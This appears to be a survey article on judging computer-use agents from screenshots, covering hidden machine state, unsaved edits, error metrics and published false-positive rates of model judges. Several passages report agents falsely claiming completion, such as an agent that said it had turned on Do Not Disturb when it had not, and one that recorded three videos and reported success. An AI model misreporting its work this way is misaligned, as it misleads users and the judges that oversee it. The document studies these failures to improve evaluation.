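# Hidden state and convincing failures: the limits of judging computer-use agents from screenshots

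## What is a screenshot-based judge asked to decide?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the graphical interface, as a person does. It receives screenshots and issues mouse clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. A user might tell it to book a table, fill in a spreadsheet or change a setting on a phone, and it works through the menus and forms until it stops. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI offer these agents to developers, and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded.

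Most evaluations of computer-use agents inspect either the final state of the computer or a recording of how it got there. A program can check the final state, for instance by opening a spreadsheet file and reading the cell that the agent had to fill. Alternatively, a second AI model, the judge, can go through the recorded screenshots and decide whether the agent completed the task. Judges are convenient and now very common, but they can be misled because screenshots can make an unfinished task look complete.

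### One run, from instruction to verdict

OpenAI gives developers a small practice exercise. On a Linux desktop with a text editor open, the task is to type a fictional note ("Dispatch #1042: ready for pickup") and save it.

OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop in which a developer's program sends the task to the model, the model returns a list of actions, and the program carries them out in order and sends back a screenshot of the updated screen. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. For the note, the model might ask for a screenshot, click in the editor, press the keys for Select All, type the text and press the keys for Save. The next screenshot shows the note in the editor window. The model then stops requesting actions and writes a closing message, presumably that it has saved the note.

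Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes nearly the same loop for Claude models. The tool offers seventeen actions, including a zoom that captures one region of the screen at full resolution. Both companies let the model send several actions at once, with a single screenshot after the last one. If the model sends the click, the typing and the Save command as one batch, and the click lands outside the editor, no screenshot shows the moment the run went wrong. Nothing in the loop checks the file either. The run ends when the model stops asking for actions or reaches a step limit. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes its actions worked without checking the result, and suggests telling it to take and assess a screenshot after every step.

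The record of the run is its trajectory. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as an alternating sequence

τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, aₙ, sₙ)

where s₀ is the screenshot at the start, a₁ the first action, s₁ the screenshot after it, and so on. Many recordings hold more than this. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, include the agent's written reasoning for each action, along with the page's underlying code and its accessibility tree, a structured text listing of the elements on the page.

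Rosset and colleagues then define a judge, which they call a verifier, as a function V(g, τ). It takes the goal g and the trajectory τ, but not the computer itself, and returns a verdict, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the note task, the judge gets the instruction and screenshots of an editor containing the right words, but not the saved file. Hidden state is any part of the computer's condition that bears on success but does not appear in the screenshots. There is usually plenty of it, since programs do much of their work off the screen. The saved file is hidden state, and it is also part of the persisted state, which is what remains in files, databases or stored settings after the application closes.

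Rosset and colleagues count a task as successful if a reasonable user would consider it done. They assume this user would forgive an agent that booked the right table through a different booking site, unless the instruction required the site it named, but would not forgive an unrequested warranty in the shopping cart. They also give a separate process score for how well the agent worked. An agent that finds the right product and then runs into a login wall can earn full process credit even though the outcome is a failure. Lù and colleagues likewise ask separately about side effects and pointless repetition. Only the outcome verdict matches what people usually mean by a benchmark's success rate, and from here on "verdict" means the outcome verdict.

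The reasonable user in this definition looks at the end state and can open the file to see what is in it, but the judge has to answer on that user's behalf from screenshots.

### What the judge receives

Judges differ most in how much of the trajectory they see. The simplest design uses only the last screenshot. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) gives a model the task description and the final screenshot, and the model returns "done" or "not done" with a confidence between 0 and 1. This takes little compute and suits tasks whose whole result is visible on the final screen. However, Sumyk and Kosovan note that many tasks depend on hidden system state, background effects or temporary interface changes that one screenshot may not show.

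Other judges see only some of the screenshots. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early and widely copied version for web tasks, in which GPT-4V received the task, the agent's final answer and the last k screenshots, and replied SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS. Users can choose k. Rosset and colleagues list a default of up to thirty screenshots for this judge, whereas *FocusMem* (2026) runs it on the last five. Two papers can therefore both report using "the WebVoyager judge" when their judges saw very different shares of a long run. *Gym-Anything* (2026) samples from the whole run, taking the first three frames, every third frame from the middle and the last three. Its judge marks a checklist, with instructions to be strict and, for the most part, to pass an item only on clear visual evidence.

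A judge can also choose screenshots by content. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a judge named WebJudge. A model first lists the key points the task requires. It then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and WebJudge keeps only those at or above a threshold. A final model call uses the key points, the chosen screenshots and the complete list of actions to return success or failure. The judge from Rosset and colleagues writes a rubric of separate criteria for the task and picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.

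Some judges receive the whole trajectory. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, sends its judge every screenshot in order, plus the full action history, once for each rubric item. Xue and colleagues object that a whole trajectory can exceed what a model can take in, and Rosset and colleagues compare the job to finding a needle in a haystack. A few judges, by contrast, use almost no screenshots. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes one that reads the actions and interface elements as text.

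Designers also disagree about whether the judge should see the agent's closing message. He and colleagues include it and tell the judge to believe the screenshots where the two conflict, but to believe the message where it mentions something the screenshots do not show. For the dispatch note, the judge would therefore take the agent's word that it saved the file. Xue and colleagues leave the message out because they found it prone to hallucination. Rosset and colleagues include it but give the screenshots precedence over anything the agent claims.

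### Checking the machine instead

In OpenAI's exercise, a program reads the file from the Linux machine after the run and reports whether the note is there, without relying on the screenshot. The exercise does not start if the note is already saved, because a file left over from an earlier attempt would pass the check even if the agent did nothing. This is a small example of a state check, in which a program reads files, databases or settings after the run to decide whether the agent completed the task.

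*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses scripts to judge agents on 369 desktop tasks. Each task starts from a stored copy of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset. When the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps, the system does some cleanup, such as saving a file or reopening an application. It then copies out the relevant data and runs a script written for that task. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, for example, the script reads the browser's cookie data. If the system saves the file during cleanup, an agent that forgot to save may not be penalized.

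*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to phones, reading the file system, the applications' databases and the system settings of an emulated Android device. To check that the agent sent a text message, it looks for the number and the wording in the messaging database. To check a drawing, it looks for a file with the right name in the right folder. Where inspecting the stored state is impractical, as in a task to set a timer without starting it, it checks the elements displayed on the screen instead.

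A state check of this kind ignores the sequence of actions. *OS-MAP* (2025) counts a run as a success whenever the system ends in the state that the task defines. *OS-Omni* (2026) allows four results (PASS, FAIL, UNDETERMINED and ERROR), so that a run the check could not settle is not recorded as a failure. Declining to rule because the evidence does not decide the question is called abstention, and a judge that must answer success or failure has no way to do this.

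Automatic checks differ in how deeply they inspect the outcome of a task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares several well-known benchmarks. WorkArena's checks read records and fields in the business software ServiceNow. WebArena's checks combine the agent's answer, the web address and the state of the page, while AssistantBench only compares the agent's answer with a reference answer.

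### Why use a judge at all?

The main reason to use a model that judges from screenshots is that it saves labour, even though a program that reads the file directly seems a better judge. Xie and colleagues needed 134 different evaluation functions for their 369 tasks, and for some tasks they had to reverse-engineer the software, for example to decrypt account information in the e-mail program Thunderbird. That effort is manageable for a few hundred tasks but a serious obstacle for a training programme that needs a great many new ones. A screenshot-based judge can start on a new task as soon as somebody has written the instruction.

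More labour does not solve the problem of getting access to an application's data. Rawles and colleagues used only applications that need no login and can keep their data on the device, which rules out a large part of what people do on their phones. A booking on a live website is stored in the company's database, which an outside researcher cannot query. The researcher can check only what the site shows, and Xue and colleagues note that rules tied to the visible site stop working when its functions or addresses change.

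Some tasks have several right answers. Lù and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to make an offer on a Google Pixel phone in a site's classified ads. A rule written around one listing would fail an agent that found a different but equally valid one. Hongliang He and colleagues could attach a stable, complete list of correct answers to only 22.3% of their web tasks. The others were open-ended, had too many acceptable answers to list, or depended on things like the current price of a flight. A person or a model that reads the instruction can in principle accept any reasonable result, but human review is slow and expensive.

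The verdicts have three uses. In a benchmark, the share of accepted runs is the agent's score. Developers can also train a model to imitate the accepted runs. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the verdict can be the reward. In all three, a wrong verdict carries over into the score or the trained model. Dong and colleagues describe a benchmark score as the output of a pipeline, in which each added judge is another measuring instrument that somebody has to validate.

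### How to score the judge

Validation needs a reference label, a verdict from people or from a state check that the evaluator treats as correct. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, with these invented results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Run failed | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The 15 failed runs that the judge accepted are false positives. The false-positive rate is their share of all failed runs, 15 out of 60, or 25%. The 4 successful runs that it rejected are false negatives, and the false-negative rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. (Many papers report recall instead, the share of successful runs that the judge accepted, here 90%.)

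Precision is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded. The judge accepted 51 runs, of which 36 had succeeded, so its precision is 36/51, about 71%. Precision is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, but it also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, graded an agent that succeeds only 20 times in 100, it would accept 18 of the 20 successes and 20 of the 80 failures, and its precision would drop to 18/38, about 47%.

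Plain accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here 36 + 45 = 81%. It can overrate a judge when one outcome is more common than the other. For example, a judge that rejected every run in the table would score 60%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the judge's accuracy on successful runs (90%) and on failed runs (75%), which gives 82.5%. A judge that always returns the same verdict scores 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

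Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement between judge and reference, 0.81, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two decided independently, each at its own acceptance rate. The judge accepts 51% of runs and the reference 40%, so by chance they would both accept 0.51 × 0.40 = 0.204 of runs and both reject 0.49 × 0.60 = 0.294. That makes pₑ = 0.498 and kappa 0.312/0.502, or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula treats both parties alike, researchers also use it to compare two judges or two human reviewers.

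All these figures assume that the judge rules on every run. If the judge can abstain, the table needs a third column. The judge's error rates can then be low simply because it declined the hard cases, so they mean little without the share of runs on which it gave no verdict.

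## How can a task look finished on screen when it is not?

Some of the errors in such a table occur because the judge misreads its screenshots. Others would remain even if the judge read every pixel correctly, because a failed run and a successful run can produce the same screenshots. The judge then has to give both runs the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

### Many machine states, one picture

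A screenshot records what the computer displays at one moment, and the display depends on only a small part of the computer's state. Files on the disk, most settings, rows further down a list and records on a company's server can all change without changing the display. Many different states therefore produce the same screenshot.

*StateAct* (2026), a paper about agents that work mainly through files and application data instead of pixels, gives the example of a spreadsheet that can display the same total whether the cell holds a formula or a typed number. If the task asked for a formula, the sheet with the typed number is wrong even though it looks the same.

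*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents 1,000 desktop tasks with programs that check the results, describes one in which the agent has to fill in commission rates for 20 sales records. It must use a nested IF formula that gives 10% for sales above 20,000, 8% for sales of at least 10,000 and 5% otherwise. An agent that worked out the 20 rates itself and typed them in would produce the same numbers on screen, but the rates would not update if the user later changed the sales figures. The checking program reads cell D2 and requires an IF formula there. Spreadsheet programs show a cell's formula in a bar above the sheet only while that cell is selected, so a recording contains this evidence only if the agent happened to select the right cell.

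A judge may be unable to tell a successful run from a failed one even when their recordings differ. The clock may show a different time or the cursor may end up in a different place, but such differences help the judge only if they carry information about success.

*Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason* (Bishop, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats operating an app as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in which the true state is hidden and the decision-maker gets only partial, noisy signs of it. A judge that reads a finished recording is worse off than the agent was, because it can't scroll down or open another window to get more signs.

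### The errors that no judge can avoid

This argument puts a number on how well any judge can do. Suppose that a share h of all runs leave recordings that nobody can tell apart, and that a fraction q of those runs succeeded. A judge that accepts them all errs on the fraction 1 − q that failed. If it rejects them all, it errs on the fraction q that succeeded. It could also accept them at random, with probability a, and then it errs on a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q of them. That expression is a straight line in a, so its lowest value lies at one end, where the judge accepts everything or rejects everything. Whatever the judge does, then,

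share of all runs judged wrongly ≥ h × min(q, 1 − q)

where min(q, 1 − q) is the smaller of the two fractions. If there are several groups of look-alike runs, each group adds a term of its own. Statisticians call the total the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any decision rule can reach with the information it has.

Take an invented example. An agent makes 200 runs on spreadsheet tasks, and 40 of them end on the same correctly edited sheet. In 30 of the 40 the agent saved the file, and in 10 it did not. Of the other 160 runs, 100 succeeded and 60 failed, and the judge gets every one of those right. Here h is 40/200 = 0.2 and q is 30/40 = 0.75, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 10 runs out of 200. The judge's options for the 40 look-alike runs are these:

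| Verdict on the 40 runs | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 10 | 0 | 95% | 14% | 0% |
| Reject all | 0 | 30 | 85% | 0% | 23% |
| Accept each with probability ½ (on average) | 5 | 15 | 90% | 7% | 12% |

The most accurate judge accepts all 40. It scores 95% but accepts 10 of the 70 failed runs. It rejects the other 60, which are all the failures that anyone could have caught from the recordings.

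The bound limits total errors, but a judge can always trade false positives for false negatives, or the reverse. Accepting the 40 runs produces 10 false positives and rejecting them produces 30 false negatives, so rejecting is better if a false positive does more than three times as much harm as a false negative. A judge that can abstain could avoid errors entirely by declining to rule on the 40, but it would then give verdicts on only 80% of the runs.

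The fraction q depends on the agent and the tasks, not on the judge. If a new version of the agent saved the file in 39 of the 40 runs, the unavoidable errors would fall from 10 to 1. If it saved the file in only 10, the best policy would change to rejecting all 40. The screenshots would look the same in each case. A judge tuned on one agent's runs may therefore have learned the wrong policy for another agent, and the look-alike recordings alone would not reveal the mistake.

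The calculation assumes that the judge has no information that distinguishes the runs, but it often does. An action log, for example, can help tell them apart. Suppose the log contains a Save keystroke in 31 of the 40 runs, made up of the 30 that saved and one where the keystroke went to a different window. A judge that accepts those 31 and rejects the other 9 makes one error instead of ten, and its false-positive rate drops from 14% to about 1.4%. The remaining error occurs because a log lists only the commands that the agent issued. As Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) put it in *VeriCUA*, the log records an attempted edit, whereas reading the file can show whether the edit persisted.

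Many editors also put an asterisk or a dot beside the file name while a document has unsaved changes. A careful judge could use this mark to tell the recordings apart, provided it is still legible in the image the judge receives. The simple judge in the comparison by Wang and colleagues shrinks each phone screenshot to 600 pixels on its long side by default. Shrinking a desktop screenshot 1,920 pixels wide in the same way would leave a ten-pixel asterisk about three pixels wide.

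Sumyk and Kosovan suggest a way to find look-alike runs without inspecting the machine: treat disagreement between judges as a sign that the evidence may be insufficient. When a final screenshot does not settle whether a task is finished, judges can reach different plausible verdicts by making different assumptions. One might assume that an agent that edited the sheet also saved it, while another requires evidence of the save. The method seems sensible, but agreement between judges does not show that the evidence is sufficient. Judges that share an assumption will agree on all 40 spreadsheet runs and be wrong about 10 of them.

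*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a count of how often a judge needs to look beyond the screen. It sorts the tasks in 321 recorded runs on Ubuntu desktops by what a judge has to inspect. In 192 runs (60%), the judge must inspect an output file, such as a document, an image or a PDF. Another 89 (28%) depend on things like application preferences, configuration files or system settings. Only 40 (12%) involve tasks that a judge can typically assess from the interface.

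The 88% figure is the share of desktop tasks on which hidden state *could* decide the outcome, not an estimate of h. If the export dialog shows the right name and folder and no error follows, the file is probably there. Many failed runs go visibly wrong long before the end. Shi and colleagues also built the collection to emphasise evidence beyond the screenshot.

### Invisible, unrecorded and overlooked evidence

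When a judge accepts a failed run, the evidence of failure was missing from its view for one of three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

Evidence is *invisible* if no screen displays it. An app may keep a record in its database that none of its pages show, or a server may have refused a request without the user being notified. Evidence is *unrecorded* if some screen would have displayed it, but no screenshot captured that screen. Evidence is *overlooked* if it is in the screenshots but the judge did not use it.

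A better judge of the same recording can only find evidence that was overlooked. Capturing unrecorded evidence requires changing the recording, for instance by having the agent open the relevant page before it stops. Checking invisible evidence requires access to the machine itself, through the files, databases and commands that a later section discusses.

A photo task in *PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the unrecorded kind. The agent had to take two photos, but the captured screenshots don't show whether it did, and according to Dai and colleagues even a human evaluator could not have told. A second agent can easily find out by opening the gallery and checking for two new photos.

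Whether a fact is invisible, unrecorded or overlooked depends on the software, the recording and the judge. If an editor has a "last saved" line somewhere in its menus, a screenshot could have shown whether the file was saved, so that fact is unrecorded rather than invisible. If the benchmark stores the page's accessibility tree, the recording includes some facts that no screenshot shows. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two existing judges that read screenshots from every step, but had to limit them to the last 15 steps because the models could not take in more. In longer runs, the judges were not shown any decisive evidence from earlier steps, even though it was in the recording. That evidence counts as overlooked here, since somebody could fix the problem without touching the machine.

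Recordings lose evidence in mundane ways. As the previous section described, several actions can go out in one batch, with a single screenshot at the end. Dai and colleagues point out that recorders typically capture the screen at fixed intervals and can miss a change in between. Recordings also differ in whether a frame shows the screen before or after the action stored with it, so Sun and colleagues have to state the order for each collection of runs they use. In one of these, the hand-labelled OSReward, the frame comes before the action. With that order, no frame shows the effect of the last action unless the recorder adds one at the end. The last action is often the one that matters, because it is where agents save or submit.

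### Unsaved edits

When a program opens a document, it copies the contents from the disk into memory. Typing changes that copy, and the window displays it. The file on the disk stays the same until the program writes the changes back. The edited text is therefore on screen both before and after a save, so a screenshot of it shows only what is in memory. If the program crashes before saving, or someone closes it and discards the changes, the edit is lost.

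Sun and colleagues list unsaved edits first among the ways a run can appear successful when it is not. They suggest using the screen as evidence of what text is visible, and separately reading the file to check whether the program saved it.

Programs also differ in when they save to disk. Many note-taking apps save continuously, so the text on screen is fairly good evidence of what is on disk. One *OpenComputer* task for Zotero, a reference manager, requires the agent to leave the program running so that it saves the updated library. Similar screenshots can support different conclusions in different applications, so a judge has to know when the application saves. Sun and colleagues observe that a request to save a note does not specify where the app stores its notes or which of its pages would show that the note persisted.

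Whether an unsaved edit counts as a failure depends on the evaluator. After the agent stops, *OpenComputer* tries to save the work in applications where persistence matters, then runs its checks. If the save works, an agent that edited a spreadsheet correctly but did not save it passes. This can also happen in OSWorld.

If the evaluator saves the file after each of the 40 spreadsheet runs, all 40 count as successes, q becomes 1, the unavoidable error vanishes, and a judge that accepts every run makes no errors. A stricter judge that rejects the 9 runs with no Save keystroke in the log is wrong nine times according to the reference label, even though a user who closed the program might have lost the work. Either convention is defensible. Saving automatically measures whether the agent could do the edit, while checking the file as the agent left it measures whether the user would have got the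 result. A judge's error rate on unsaved edits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention produced the label.

### Settings and exported files

Changing a setting often has no immediate visible effect. For example, a change to the default PDF program becomes visible the next time somebody opens a PDF. Shi and colleagues list default programs, application preferences and configuration files among the evidence that screenshots do not capture.

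Many preference windows apply changes only when the user presses OK or Apply. An agent can tick the right box and then close the window with Cancel or the Escape key, which returns it to the same application window as pressing OK would. The recording still contains a frame with the box ticked, but under the rules that Sun and colleagues adopt for their own verifier, a frame from before an action shows what the agent intended and cannot alone confirm the result. Reopening the preference window to check the box would give much stronger evidence.

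A file export can also look finished when it is not. In the main example from Shi and colleagues, the agent has to export a LibreOffice presentation as an image named res.png on the desktop. The presentation looks the same after the export because the new file is outside the application's window. If the agent then shows the desktop folder, a screenshot can confirm that a file with that name exists, but someone has to open the image to check its contents. In a music-notation task in *OpenComputer*, the agent has to save a score and then export it as an uncompressed MusicXML file, a text format for sheet music. The checks require both files to have exactly four parts. If an agent exported the score before correcting it, the page on screen could look right while the exported file was out of date.

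### Content outside the frame

A window shows only part of a long document or list. *StateAct* mentions spreadsheet rows that are hidden or off screen, and Wei and colleagues describe agents that edit a field inside a collapsed, partly visible panel.

Terminals, the text windows in which people type commands, are a particularly bad case because new output pushes old lines off the top. A screenshot captures one scroll position, and the judge has to guess at the rest. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the decisive evidence is an error line and a missing output file. They report that the gap between a judge and a checking program is larger in this kind of work, such as with developer tools or the 3D program Blender, because success often depends on earlier log lines or intermediate files that never appear on screen together.

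Apps also shorten text to fit. Dai and colleagues describe a task in which the user asks for the titles of all events on October 28 in a phone calendar. The agent saw only part of the event names and gave a wrong answer. A judge comparing this answer with the screenshots would find the same shortened names. The agent could have opened each event to see its full title, but it didn't, so the screenshots don't contain the full titles.

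A single screenshot can establish that something is present, such as a contact with the right phone number, but instructions involving "all", "none" or "exactly one" are much harder to check because the judge needs the whole list. Another task from Dai and colleagues, which they use to show how little of an app the agent sees at a time, is to delete duplicate recipes from a cooking app while keeping one copy of each. To confirm success, a judge would need to have seen every recipe in the app in enough detail to tell whether any two were exact duplicates.

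In one test by Sun and colleagues, an agent was told to record one video, but it recorded three and reported that it had finished. Two automatic judges wrongly passed the run. One was a model that received the instruction and the final screenshot, and a camera app's final screen usually looks much the same after three clips as after one. The other was a program that a model had written for this task. It had full access to the phone, but it may have checked only whether a new video existed. *VeriCUA*, the verifier that Sun and colleagues built, found the extra clips by reading the phone's media store, the database in which Android lists its photos and videos. Sun and colleagues count the agent's report as a false claim of completion because they read numbers in an instruction as exact, though some users would accept the extra clips.

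Structured recordings can recover some of what the window cuts off. In a web shopping run from the same paper, the final screen shows cheap shoes, which is what the user seems to have wanted. The page's accessibility tree lists prices above the limit and shows that the agent had landed on a keyword search instead of the category page. A judge that sees only the screenshot has little reason to object. Such trees also have drawbacks. In a typical phone screen that Bishop and colleagues examine, a third of the text description concerns elements the user cannot see, and other elements, such as icons, lack labels explaining what they do. Bishop and colleagues regard this as noise that makes the agent's work harder. For a judge, the invisible third may contain the information it needs, or may lead it to believe that the user can see something that is not on the screen.

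### The right edit in the wrong place

Sometimes an agent enters the right content in the wrong place, and the result looks nearly right. In one case from Wei and colleagues, an agent needed to type "alpha" into one spreadsheet cell and "beta" into the next, but it typed "alpha beta" into the first. Spreadsheet programs let long text run over into an empty neighbouring cell, so the two words can appear roughly where they belong. Wei and colleagues note that the sheet looks especially plausible when the grid lines are thin or the judge receives a shrunken image. A program that reads the workbook can immediately detect that one cell contains both words and the other is empty.

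Whether that evidence is invisible, unrecorded or overlooked depends on the run. If the agent clicked on the first cell after typing, the bar above the sheet would have shown "alpha beta" as the contents of a single cell, and a judge that missed the mistake overlooked the evidence. If the agent never went back, the judge has only the spacing between the two words to go by. Wei and colleagues mention a similar mistake, in which the agent formats the wrong selection. The change of format is visible on the screen, but the judge has to compare the edges of the formatted area with the instruction to see that it covers the wrong cells.

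Records in a database are easier to confuse than cells, because the form for editing one record looks like the form for editing the next. In one *PRORE* task, the agent must change a May 13, 2024 transaction in a budgeting app from an expense to income and add the note "Gift". A screenshot of an income entry with that note is weak evidence of success unless it also shows the date. If the agent had edited the transaction above or below, everything else on the screen would still match the request.

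In two runs from Sun and colleagues, judges missed errors that were visible in the recording. In a long desktop run that ended with a finished export, the agent put text at the top that should have been centred. A preview frame clearly shows the mistake, and *VeriCUA* caught it by going back to that frame, but every competing judge passed the run based on the export. In a phone run, the agent picked a park and gave an answer that reads well. A map 18 steps before the end shows a closer park, but two of the three competing judges accepted the answer.

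The comparison depended partly on which frames each judge received, not only on how well it read them. One of the three judges receives only the last three frames, so it cannot have seen the map. The other two work from at most six and eight frames of the run. Wang and colleagues likewise found that some judges missed evidence in an earlier frame because they concentrated on the last one. In runs like these, the recording contained everything the judge needed, so hidden machine state does not explain the error.

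### Actions that take no effect

What happens on the machine may differ from what the agent commanded. Bishop and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen. The system may fail to perform any action, click the wrong element, or do the wrong thing to the right element, such as typing the wrong text into the correct field. Pop-up advertisements and delays that make the screen appear frozen add to the problem.

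They also give a rough idea of how often this happened to an agent of that time, which ran on Google's PaLM 2 model and read the screen as text. Assuming that every command was carried out as issued would have been right for 85% of the steps. Today's agents, which look at the screen directly, presumably miss far less, but even small error rates add up over long runs. If each action has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, a run of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395).

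Most failed clicks do little harm. The agent expects a new page, does not see it in the next screenshot, and tries again. A failed click causes trouble when a successful one would have led to the same screen, or to one the agent cannot tell apart from it.

Cui and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb mode on an Ubuntu computer. The agent opens the right menu and tries to click the switch, but in the next screenshot the menu has closed and only the desktop is visible. Cui and colleagues do not know why; the menu may have timed out, or the click may have landed beside the switch. They report that nothing in the screenshot shows whether the mode is on. The agent says it has turned the mode on, but it has not.

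A judge with only this recording sees a sensible sequence of actions, an ordinary desktop and a confident message. One more click would have captured the missing evidence. When Cui and colleagues let a second agent inspect the computer, it first noticed a notification about software updates on the desktop, which seemed odd if notifications were off. It then reopened the menu and found the switch grey.

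A task on a website can also fail after the agent presses Submit, because the server can refuse the form that the browser sends. The last seat may have gone, the login may have expired, or a field may break a rule that the page did not check. A well-designed site reports the refusal clearly. On other sites, the message may be at the top of a long page while the agent is looking at the bottom, or it may only arrive later by e-mail.

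Some interfaces also show a change before the server has confirmed it, which programmers call an optimistic update. The app displays the new state as soon as the user taps, sends the request in the background, and restores the old state if the server refuses. This makes the app feel fast, and the occasional reversal is only a small annoyance to people. But if an agent stops as soon as the change appears, the last screenshot shows success even if the app reverses the change a second or two later. Waiting a moment and reloading the page would usually reveal the failure.

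### Successes that look like failures

The bound counts errors in both directions, and the same gaps in the evidence also make judges reject good work. In one phone run from Sun and colleagues, the agent built a playback queue in the order the user wanted. The only proof was in the app's database, and the two automatic judges that had passed the three video clips both marked this run as a failure. Wang and colleagues report a similar case in which the agent queued the songs but never opened the queue page, so no screenshot shows the queue. A judge that requires a visible result will reject such runs, but accepting them based on the sequence of taps would also mean accepting any run where a tap missed its target.

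A judge can also have the evidence but lack the knowledge to interpret it. In tests by Dai and colleagues, an agent asked to turn on Bluetooth tapped "Pair new device", which on that phone also turns Bluetooth on. The judging model did not account for this and wrongly failed the run, even though it was shown the tap. Someone who knew Android well would have passed the run from the same recording.

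Similar file names caused another mistaken rejection in the same paper. The agent had to move a note named shy_king_copy.md from one folder to another. It did so in 11 steps and returned to the original folder, where a different note, final_shy_king_copy.md, was still in the crowded list. The judge mistook that note for the one that should have moved and rejected the run. A careful reader could have told the names apart and concluded that the right note had left the folder, but not that it had arrived in the other one. A second agent needed five steps to open that folder and check.

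## How often do judges accept unfinished work, and how do we know it was unfinished?

To measure how often a judge is misled, researchers collect recorded runs, get a reference label for each, and count how often the judge disagrees. The result depends on the judge's backbone (the model it runs on) and on which screenshots it receives. It also depends on the labels, because the people and programs that supply them make mistakes too.

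### Judges scored against state checks

Sun and colleagues tested a very simple judge, which received the instruction and the final screenshot and answered in one word, with no option to abstain. It judged agents' attempts at tasks in AndroidWorld, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, a benchmark set in scientific desktop software. The reference labels came from each benchmark's official evaluator, which inspects the machine.

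| Environment | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 30.3% | 79.3% | 78.4% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.0% | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 40.0% | 42.9% | 71.6% |

On OSWorld, 201 of the 361 runs failed, and the judge accepted about 56 of those failures. On ScienceBoard, it accepted 32 of 129 failures and 24 of 40 successes, so most of the runs it accepted were failures. Its false-positive rate was slightly lower than on OSWorld, but the agents succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the scientific tasks, so there were few successes to accept.

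The AndroidWorld figure is based on only 41 failed runs, of which the judge accepted about six. A true rate of roughly 7% to 28% could produce that count, so the table does not show that phone tasks are easier to judge than desktop tasks.

The judge and the agents ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A judge that makes the same mistakes about an app as the agent might be more likely to accept its work. However, switching the judge to the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its accuracy on AndroidWorld only from 78.4% to 79.7%. We would expect such a small gain if the final screenshot often lacks the decisive evidence, although two models from one family may also make the same errors.

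Sumyk and Kosovan ran the same kind of test with older models on three operating systems, again using the benchmarks' own outcomes as labels. GPT-4o judged 91% of runs correctly in macOSWorld, 77% in OSWorld (which runs on Linux) and 71% in Windows Agent Arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 89%, 79% and 75% correctly, and three small open models did worse on all three benchmarks.

These are plain accuracy figures, which are hard to interpret without knowing how often the agents succeeded. Sumyk and Kosovan attribute the gap between operating systems to the complexity of the environments. Pairs of judges also agreed less (by kappa) on Windows and Linux, which gives this explanation some support. However, 91% accuracy on macOS does not show that a judge there would catch an unsaved file.

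### Judges scored against people

Wei and colleagues gave their judge much more information. It read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked out the steps most likely to contain evidence for each item on a checklist, and examined the screenshots from those steps. It could retrieve more screenshots if needed. State checks marked the same checklist by inspecting the machine, and human annotators reviewed the same 120 desktop runs. The judge reached the same overall verdict as the annotators on 95 runs (79%), and the state checks did so on 113 (94%).

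The gap was much smaller on single checklist items, with 92.2% agreement for the judge and 97.3% for the state checks. But tasks in this benchmark have about seven checks on average, and an agent has to pass all of them, so one mistaken item can turn a failed run into an accepted one. The 25 runs on which the judge and the people disagreed include errors in both directions, so we can't calculate a false-positive rate from that number.

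Rosset and colleagues report both error rates for the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge on web tasks, using recordings of Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on the WebTailBench benchmark. At least two annotators managed by Browserbase, an outside company, labelled each of 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. The WebVoyager judge received up to thirty screenshots but not the agent's actions, while WebJudge received the actions but at most five screenshots.

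| Judge | Backbone | False positives, in-house runs | False negatives, in-house runs | False positives, Browserbase runs | False negatives, Browserbase runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |

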